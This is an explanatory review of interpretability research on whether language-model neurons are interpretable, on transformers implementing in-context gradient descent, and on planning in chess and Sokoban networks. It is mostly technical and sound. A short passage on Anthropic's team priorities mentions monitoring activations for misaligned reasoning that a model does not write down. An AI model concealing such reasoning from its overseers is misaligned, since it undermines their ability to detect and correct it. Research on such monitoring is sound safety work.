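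For a given model size, making the weights sparser made predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They had only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing ones. Sparse models this small may also never develop the kind of internal search that worries safety researchers.

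### The return to neurons

The case for transcoders depends on neurons being too mixed to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to write the 2020 essay on circuits in image networks, argued that this premise is wrong. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reinterprets the essay's main example of superposition, a car feature spread across neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The original explanation was that the network stored the car feature there for later layers to recover, but Cammarata reports that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons.

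Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's last layers mostly on flaws in its design and on weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to have unrelated functions started with one function, which broadened in small steps. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

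For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these positive and negative halves have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related ones. These shares depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one function.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a related claim on another Qwen model, which sends each token through a small selection of its MLP blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the selected blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used these to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the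 alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

A larger model can need a smaller share of its neurons for each token and still leave far more to trace. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token.

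Anthropic published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

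Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

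If these results hold up, researchers could trace circuits through a model's own neurons, without reconstruction error or the risk that a transcoder computes things differently from the model. But neurons have done worse in some direct comparisons. Even when Ameisen and colleagues set weak neuron activations to zero, transcoders did substantially better on their measures of accuracy and interpretability. Li and Subramani found that the neurons important for a task varied greatly from one example to the next. Interpretable neurons also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular positions.

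Some researchers doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from trying to understand models completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One example is monitoring a model's activations for misaligned reasoning that it does not write down. Such monitoring has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its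 reasoning.

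## Gradient descent learned inside a transformer

Researchers who trace circuits usually start with something a model does and look for the parts responsible, but those studying in-context gradient descent start with a known algorithm and ask whether a transformer has learned it in training. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) proposed that a transformer learns from the examples in its prompt by fitting a small inner model to them. This inner model exists only in the activations, and each attention layer improves it by one gradient step while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

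A year later, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) extended the claim to transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. The paper calls the inner process a mesa-optimiser, but whether it is the kind of optimiser that worries safety researchers is a separate question. Both groups trained their transformers on numbers instead of text, so they could calculate exactly what gradient descent would predict.

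### A gradient step made of attention

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. The inner model predicts y = wx and starts with w = 0. Its error on the pairs is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

and the gradient of this error is Σ (w x_i − y_i) x_i. At w = 0, the gradient is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1.0 and the prediction for 3 becomes 3.0.

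Linear attention can produce the same number without computing w. It leaves out softmax and uses the products of queries and keys as attention weights. If the keys are the x-values and the values are the y-values, the attention weights are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the head adds up 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Scaling this by 0.1 gives 3.0. Gradient descent adds up the products of x and y and then multiplies by the query, whereas attention multiplies by the query first.

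For the second step, the gradient at w = 1 is −(1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = −5, so w becomes 1.5 and the prediction becomes 4.5. The transformer gets the same result by changing the data instead of the weight. Its first layer also updates the pairs in the prompt, subtracting the inner model's predictions from their y-values, so 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same attention to these remainders and adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 to the earlier 3.0, which gives 4.5.

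A single step from zero can also be described without optimisation, as a form of kernel smoothing that sums the y-values, each weighted by how similar its x-value is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, but argued that the description is too limited for deeper networks, where later layers work on the remaining errors. One-layer networks are the easiest to match to gradient descent, but the match is therefore weak evidence that they optimise anything step by step.

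### Proposition 1

The 2023 paper deals with sequences of vectors s_1, s_2 and so on, in which each vector is both the target for the one before it and the input for the one after it. The inner model is a matrix Φ that predicts the next vector from the current one. At time t, its objective is

L_t(Φ) = Σ_(t′=1 to t−1) ½ ‖s_(t′+1) − Φ s_t′‖²

Proposition 1 assumes that each position t already holds three things: an initial prediction Φ₀ s_t, the current vector s_t, and the previous vector s_(t−1). One linear attention head can then take a gradient step with step size η:

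- Its QK circuit scores each position t′ by the dot product of the vector stored there as the predecessor, s_(t′−1), with the current vector, s_t.
- Its OV circuit writes η (s_t′ − Φ₀ s_(t′−1)), which is the initial model's error at that position times the step size.

Adding up the errors, weighted by the scores, changes the prediction from Φ₀ s_t to

(Φ₀ − η ∇L_t(Φ₀)) s_t

which is what the inner model would predict after one gradient step. The head does this for every position in parallel.

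An induction head makes the same comparison, but softmax concentrates its attention on the best match. In the worked example, a softmax average of the y-values 2 and 4 cannot exceed 4, while further gradient steps bring the prediction closer to 6. Von Oswald and colleagues also showed that softmax matching predicts worse as the vectors gain dimensions, even when the sequences lengthen in proportion, whereas a fitted linear model is barely affected.

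Stacking several such layers does not give ordinary gradient descent in a model that reads from left to right. Earlier positions can't use later data, so their remainders come from incomplete versions of the inner model. Proposition 2 avoids this problem by using most of the layers to transform the input. They approximate

(S Sᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s_t

where the columns of S are the past vectors and λ controls regularisation, which keeps Φ small. A single gradient step then gives the regularised least-squares answer. In the worked example without regularisation, the transformation divides the query by 1² + 2² = 5 to get 0.6. One step of size 1 from zero then gives 10 × 0.6 = 6, the exact answer.

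### Evidence from trained networks

These constructions show what attention can compute, so the researchers also examined what training produces. In 2022 they trained a single layer of linear attention on tasks that each had their own random rule and ten example pairs, with ten input numbers and one output per pair. After a correction for scale, the trained weight matrices matched the constructed ones closely enough to see by eye. Averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. The trained layer and gradient descent also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

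Deeper networks of linear attention did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

x_j ← (I − γ X Xᵀ) x_j

This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. For a five-layer transformer with separate weights in each layer, the researchers had to tune a step size and a value of γ for each layer. The trained and constructed models' predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging their weights no longer worked, so the match at this depth is only in behaviour.

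In the 2023 experiments, most sequences came from simulated systems in which a random matrix turned each state into the next. Each sequence had a new matrix, so memorising one could not help. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the linear-attention networks tokens that already contained the current and previous vectors. A trained one-layer network implemented Proposition 1 almost exactly. For six layers, an expression with 16 parameters per head could replace the original 3,200, but the researchers could not interpret it directly as an optimisation method, so they turned to probes.

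They also trained full transformers, with softmax, MLP layers and layer normalisation, which received only one observation per token. These networks had to combine neighbouring observations themselves, and the first layer learned to do so. After training, it attended to the current and previous positions, and a probe on its output recovered the previous observation almost perfectly. This is what a previous-token head does. On the gradient-descent account, the layer builds a training set of inputs and targets. When each observation showed only part of the system's state, the first layer kept several past observations, which a least-squares method would need.

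To test the later layers, the researchers replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. From the second layer on, the replacement made little difference if the vectors had enough dimensions. A linear layer could not approximate the first layer.

Probes also recovered both the next observation and the transformed input from Proposition 2 more accurately at later layers and with longer contexts. The result for the transformed input is more informative, because the next observation should become easier to read in any network that gradually improves its prediction. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell as the context grew, almost exactly matching the errors of three and seven steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the networks.

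| Finding | Linear attention | Full transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights match a gradient step | Yes, almost exactly for one layer | Not shown |
| First layer combines neighbouring observations | Supplied in the input | Yes |
| Probes recover the predicted quantities better with depth | Yes | Yes |
| Error matches the same number of algorithm steps | Yes | Yes |

Softmax explains part of the difference. In the 2022 experiments, one softmax head could not match a gradient step, but two came closer because their unwanted terms had opposite signs and nearly cancelled.

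The account also explains an initial rise in error on a type of prompt the transformers hadn't seen in training. Von Oswald and colleagues trained the full transformers only on continuous sequences, then tested them on prompts of unrelated pairs, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on. As the prompt got longer, the error rose slightly and then fell. The first layer joins every pair of neighbouring tokens, so it also treats x_2 as the target for y_1, which adds false examples to the in-context training set. A least-squares model trained on the same overlapping pairs showed the same initial rise. Adding a learned separator token to the prompt improved the transformers' predictions.

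### Preconditioning and second-order methods

GD++ and Proposition 2 already go beyond plain gradient descent, and later work asked which algorithm training actually favours. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the best possible single layer of linear attention takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size for each direction. If the inputs have variance λ_i in direction i and there are n examples, the step size in that direction is

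1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) λ_i + (1/n) Σ_k λ_k )

With ten examples and two directions of variance 100 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.008 and 0.089. With unlimited examples they would be 0.01 and 1, which fully compensates for the difference in variance. With few examples, the second term makes the steps smaller, much as regularisation does. If all directions have the same variance, the formula reduces to plain gradient descent, which explains why the 2022 experiments found it. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues showed mainly that preconditioned descent occurs at certain points where the training gradient is zero, so their theory does not prove that training ends there.

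Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that full transformers use something faster. They trained a 12-layer network of the GPT-2 type, with softmax, on problems with 20 input numbers and up to 40 examples. They then fitted a new output layer to each intermediate layer, so they could see what the network would have predicted at that depth. They compared its errors with those of gradient descent and of Iterative Newton, a second-order method that improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = XᵀX:

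M_(k+1) = 2M_k − M_k S M_k

In the worked example, S is 5 and its inverse is 0.2. If M starts at 0.1, the next values are 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.199. Multiplying each value of M by Σ x_i y_i = 10 and by the query, 3, gives the predictions.

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| Fourth | 5.63 | 5.98 |

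Each additional Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match it, so the two methods progress similarly at first, but Newton's method soon becomes much faster. In the trained transformer, each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers matched hundreds of gradient steps. On harder problems, where half the directions had 100 times the variance of the others, the network performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge.

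This rules out one plain gradient step per layer in these networks, but it does not single out Newton's method. BFGS, which also uses information about curvature, matched the layers in a similar way, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run one iteration of Newton's method per layer, but each trained layer seemed to match about three iterations, so the proof probably does not describe what the trained layers do. Fu and colleagues also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent reached second-order speed by implicitly approximating the inverse, which makes their disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues smaller than it looks.

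In the worked example, the exact solution to simple linear regression is the division 10/5 = 2. Attention multiplies and adds, which suits gradient descent, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that repeated gradient steps amount to doing the division by multiplication and addition. But *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that its trained transformer mainly learned to calculate the exact solution without taking gradient descent steps.

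### When plain gradient descent fails to emerge

The training data also affect which algorithm appears. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed one layer of linear attention trained to predict sequences in which each vector is a fixed matrix W times the previous one. They proved that the trained layer performs one plain gradient step if, for the first vector of each sequence, the product of any coordinate and powers of up to three others averages zero. Independent coordinates with mean zero satisfy this condition. It stops training from mixing different coordinates in the weights, although the proof also assumes that the initial weights do not mix them.

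Zheng and colleagues then considered sequences that break the condition. Training on these could still produce plain gradient descent if they restricted the structure of the weights, but generally did not otherwise. Even where the gradient step does emerge, it may predict poorly. For example, if the first vector follows a standard normal distribution, the trained layer cannot recover the rule that generates the sequence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes the learned rule as strongly dependent on the training distribution. Results from one kind of synthetic data therefore may not carry over to another, let alone to text.

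### Tests on language models

Language models learn from text that rarely consists of lists of examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, therefore distinguish the claim that some transformer weights can implement gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. For language models, most of the evidence above supports only the first claim.

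To test the second, they gave Meta's language model LLaMA-7B one to eight text classification examples in its prompt. They also fine-tuned copies of the model on the same examples by gradient descent and tested these without examples in the prompt. In some copies they changed all the weights, and in others only the value matrix of a single layer, where the 2022 construction stores the inner model's initial weights. They compared the prompted model with the fine-tuned copies on accuracy, the ten most probable next tokens, and the probabilities of the tokens that appeared in both top-ten lists.

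The prompted and fine-tuned models behaved differently on all three measures. When two prompts contained the same examples in a different order, their outputs were more similar to each other than to those of a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a set of news articles, its accuracy was 42 per cent with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512, while prompting reached similar accuracy with only a few. Shen and colleagues suggest that the examples in a prompt may help the model recognise a task it has already learned.

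This is good evidence against some researchers' claim that prompting LLaMA-7B is equivalent to fine-tuning it. It is weaker evidence against an inner model, because such a model would exist in the activations, and changing one value matrix is only a guess at how to imitate it. Shen and colleagues concede that they could not search every possible part of the network.

Two of their other arguments are also limited. They point out that the constructed weight matrices contain far more zeros than LLaMA's, but rotating the residual stream would remove most of those zeros without changing the computation. They also argue that gradient descent on a whole batch ignores the order of the examples, whereas LLaMA's predictions depend on it. But a stack of layers built on Proposition 1 would generally be sensitive to order too, because earlier positions can't use later ones.

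More recently, *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) gave a pretrained language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, synthetic linear regression problems and compared its average error with those of one gradient step and GD++. This tests the hypothesis on a real language model, but equal average errors would not show that the model uses either algorithm.

### From matching outputs to changing the steps

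Different algorithms can give the same answers. In the worked example, gradient descent and Newton's method both predict 3.0 and then 4.5, and with enough steps both reach 6, as does direct division. Comparing final predictions is least informative when the network has nearly solved the problem, because every good method then agrees. Comparing predictions layer by layer, as Fu and colleagues did, rules out more candidates, but it cannot rule out a method that improves at the same rate as the network.

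The Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which the transformer infers what process generated the examples, can be compatible with gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) presents the two as alternatives, but in the 2023 experiments, the regularised least-squares solution is also the most probable model given the data and a suitable prior. The Bayesian account can therefore correctly describe which answer the network gives, while the gradient-descent account describes how the network computes it.

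Methods that agree on ordinary inputs can give different answers on unusual ones. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites 2024 research on transformers performing linear regression, which tested adversarial attacks, or changes to a prompt meant to cause errors. The attacks transferred poorly from transformers to classical algorithms, and even between transformers trained from different random seeds. If the transformers faithfully ran the classical algorithms, they should mostly fail on the same prompts as those algorithms.

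A more direct test would change an intermediate quantity and check whether later layers respond as the algorithm requires, which recovering the quantity with a probe would not show. In the worked example, the first gradient step leaves remainders of 1 and 2. If a researcher changed the second remainder to 3, the next layer should add 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 3 × 6) = 2.1, and the prediction should be 5.1 instead of 4.5. A network running Newton's method should instead hold an estimate of the inverse. Changing this estimate from 0.15 back to 0.1 should set the method back one iteration, so the next prediction should be 4.5 instead of 5.63.

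*In-Context Algebra* (2025) combines the two kinds of evidence. It first identifies several algorithms that could explain how a transformer solves algebra problems in its prompt, including copying an earlier answer and eliminating impossible ones. It then uses activation patching to test how the network carries out these algorithms.

In regression, a network may spread the inner model over many activations, and a patch could activate a dormant pathway. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies a setting that avoids some of these difficulties, because the transformer must output the inner model's weights instead of only the answer to the query. Researchers can then read each estimate of the weights directly, and could edit it before the next step. But a network trained to write out its estimates may work differently from one that must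 reach the answer in a single pass.

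## Look-ahead and planning in game-playing networks

In a maze or a board game, the best next move depends on the moves that come after it, so a network that chooses well in a single pass may have to work out some of those later moves first. Games are useful for testing whether it does, because their rules are exact and other programs can supply the best line of play, so researchers know which future moves to look for in the activations.

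### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths through trees. Their paper, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, gives the most complete account of its kind. Each tree had 16 nodes, with edges running from the root towards the leaves. The prompt listed the edges, then named a leaf as the goal and the root as the starting point, and the network had to output the nodes on the path between them. The network had six layers with one attention head each, and it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

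The first step is hard because nothing at the root shows which branch leads to the goal. Working backwards is easier, since every node has only one parent. Suppose the edges include 1→9, 1→4, 9→3 and 3→7, the path starts at 1 and the goal is 7. The network finds the next node as follows:

1. In layer 1, the head copies the start of each edge into the position of its end, so the position of 7 now also holds 3. It also copies the goal, 7, into the last position of the prompt.
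2. In layer 2, the head attends from the last position to the edge that ends in 7, and copies the start of that edge, 3.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that ends in 3 and copies 9.
4. In layer 4, the head finds the edge that ends in 9 and copies 1. This is the current node, so the next node on the path is 9.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. Like induction heads, they depend on an earlier head that stores each token's predecessor. But while an induction head continues [A][B] … [A] with [B], a deduction head matches the current token with an earlier copy of itself and copies the stored predecessor, so [A][B] … [B] gives [A]. The result goes into the residual stream at the last position, where the head in the next layer can use it as its query and repeat the operation, producing a chain of steps.

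If this account is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position, even if the rest of the trees differ. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by swapping outputs between such trees, a method called causal scrubbing, and the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than ordinary patching provides, because the hypothesis had to predict which replacements would leave performance intact.

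Layer 1 stores the edges, which leaves five layers for climbing the tree. The network has two other mechanisms for longer paths. One uses positions that carry no information the task still needs, such as commas, as working memory. Deduction heads climb from other nodes at these positions in parallel, and later layers merge the resulting path segments. For example, if the last position holds B→C→G and another holds A→E→B, merging them connects A to G. Replacing the contents of these positions with those from another tree did not affect performance on paths of up to four edges and barely affected it on paths of five, but performance on longer paths fell significantly.

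The other mechanism is a rule of thumb in the last two layers. It favours children of the current node that have children of their own, because a long path cannot end at the next node. This helps the network guess, but it doesn't show which branch contains the goal.

Other transformers can search more than one step per layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found networks in which each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it. Merging these sets lets the search range grow exponentially with depth, yet the networks still struggled on larger graphs. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two nodes are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across, or 729 steps for six layers. Training on graphs within this limit favoured the general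 algorithm, while training on larger graphs favoured a heuristic based on how many connections each node has.

The task also does not determine which algorithm a network learns. A network in *Spectral Journey* (2025) predicts shortest paths from distances between learned embeddings, without a step-by-step search.

Brinkmann and colleagues' network computes later steps before earlier ones, but it hardly needs to search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) points out that a tree has at most one path between two nodes. The network therefore never has to choose between routes as it climbs from the goal.

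### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which its developers built simply to play well. The engine normally combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that explores possible continuations, but Jenner and colleagues removed the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It receives one position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Without any search, a slightly smaller version has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

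Leela has one residual stream for each of the 64 squares. The logit of a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might also represent future moves at the squares those moves involve.

The researchers wanted positions that simple heuristics could not solve, so they took 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which a much smaller network gave more than 10 per cent probability to one of the player's winning moves. From the rest, they kept only puzzles in which Leela found the winning moves and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a Black pawn captures it, and a White rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, h4 is the target square of the third move.

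For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted position by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose changes that made Leela stop selecting the winning move but had little effect on the smaller network. Patching between the two positions should mainly reveal computations that the smaller network lacks.

They measured the effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They also excluded that square, the first move's target and the corrupted square, and found the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. This averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

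The important square changed with depth. It was the corrupted square in early layers, the third move's target in middle layers, and the first move's target in late layers, where the network reads off its answer. Attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) often attends from the first move's target square to the third's, which carries some of the information from the third to the first. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

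Other heads seem to carry information about the consequences of a future move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading information from the third move's target square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

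After layer 12, a probe could also identify the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights. Such accuracy is possible because the puzzles were selected to have predictable replies. In most positions, the third move would depend on a reply that is uncertain.

These experiments show that Leela looks ahead along one line of play. It represents a later move, and its present choice depends on that representation. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares many lines. The effects were strongest when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Such puzzles made up 83 per cent of the selected set, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary positions.

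### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer puzzles without a checkmate. Leela therefore seems to use different heads for different kinds of position.

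In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's target square noticeably affected the first move. Patching the seventh move's target square had only a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concluded that seven moves is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

Cruz tested whether Leela compares alternative lines of play, using 609 positions from about four million puzzles. In each position, Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent each, and both moves led to a predictable continuation. When Cruz patched the target square of the third move in one line, the probability of the first move in the other line often rose. The later consequences of both lines therefore seem to affect the choice of first move.

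This does not show how the network compares the lines. Leela's move probabilities must add up to one, so making one move less likely makes the others more likely. The same result would occur if Leela assessed each line separately and only the final softmax combined the results. The effects were also smaller than in puzzles with one line, and Cruz plotted them for groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

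### When later layers override the right move

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for positions where the same network finds the winning move at an intermediate layer but then outputs a different one. They used a version of the logit lens, which turns an intermediate layer's activations into a prediction. For Leela, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and used the usual output stage to select a move.

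These partial networks grew stronger with depth in a tournament against one another, from a rating of 351 for the input alone to 1,117 three layers before the end and 2,268 for the full network. But in many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer and was later overtaken. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

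To check whether an intermediate layer had found the right move by chance, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and removing the same attention weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. A probe found the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. Patching had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the winning move started with a lower probability. Look-ahead therefore seems to work normally in these positions.

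In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move was still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP layer displaced it. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of cases, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaced the right move with one that neither captured a piece nor gave check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They scored moves using the hand-written measures of king safety and threats in Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and found that later layers put more weight on safety.

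They tested this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations. The best setting, applied just before the override, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it corrected 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

With steering in this direction, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set for which no layer had found the answer, so the steering did more than remove an override. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and attacks, so a general push towards aggressive play would help with many of them. The intervention is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but Sandmann and colleagues have not traced how the network implements that preference.

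They also checked whether the training objective was at fault. Training teaches Leela's network to match how often the external search visits each move. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the winning move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of them. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the right answer. The network probably learned to favour safe moves because they usually work in the training games, and it still favours them in the rare positions where they fail.

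Leela's network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's chosen move. But this comparison requires running the network separately on each new position, so it does not show that the same evaluation was available inside the pass that chose the move.

A circuit can compute the right answer without determining the output. Someone who had found only the look-ahead heads would predict the wrong move in these 8,648 positions.

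### Paths that grow and retreat in Sokoban

The clearest evidence that a network handles alternatives comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network, called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is a recurrent convolutional network, not a transformer, and has no attention heads. Its three layers run three times before each move. It carries memory from one move to the next in 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving levels, and gave it no explicit model of what each move would do.

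Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required a planner to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the board.

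The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when plotted together. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. In some examples, the network first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the network's predictions of its own later actions improved, as they would if it were still searching.

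To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a longer one. They edited the memory so that the short route looked unused and the longer one looked planned. The player then took the longer route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer they edited. For routes along which the player pushed a box, the edits succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts. Random edits of similar size succeeded at most 34 per cent of the time on average.

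The evidence that the network evaluated its routes still rested on selected examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the mechanism in the weights of another network with the same design. They could read the plan directly from 59 of the 96 channels, which they call path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Long-term channels hold moves more than about ten steps away, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

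The network changes these values with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square:

- **Starting:** some kernels mark a few squares beside each box and each target.
- **Extending:** others lengthen a path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker kernels add turns.
- **Pruning:** walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The extension kernels carry these back along the path and erase the steps that led to the obstacle, which lets another route grow.
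- **Selecting:** channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until the strongest remains.

Suppose a box must move five squares to the right. The "box right" channel might start with marks on the first and last of the five squares from which the player must push it. Extending the path by one square from each end marks the second and fourth squares, and another extension marks the third, which completes the path.

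To test the role of the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent.

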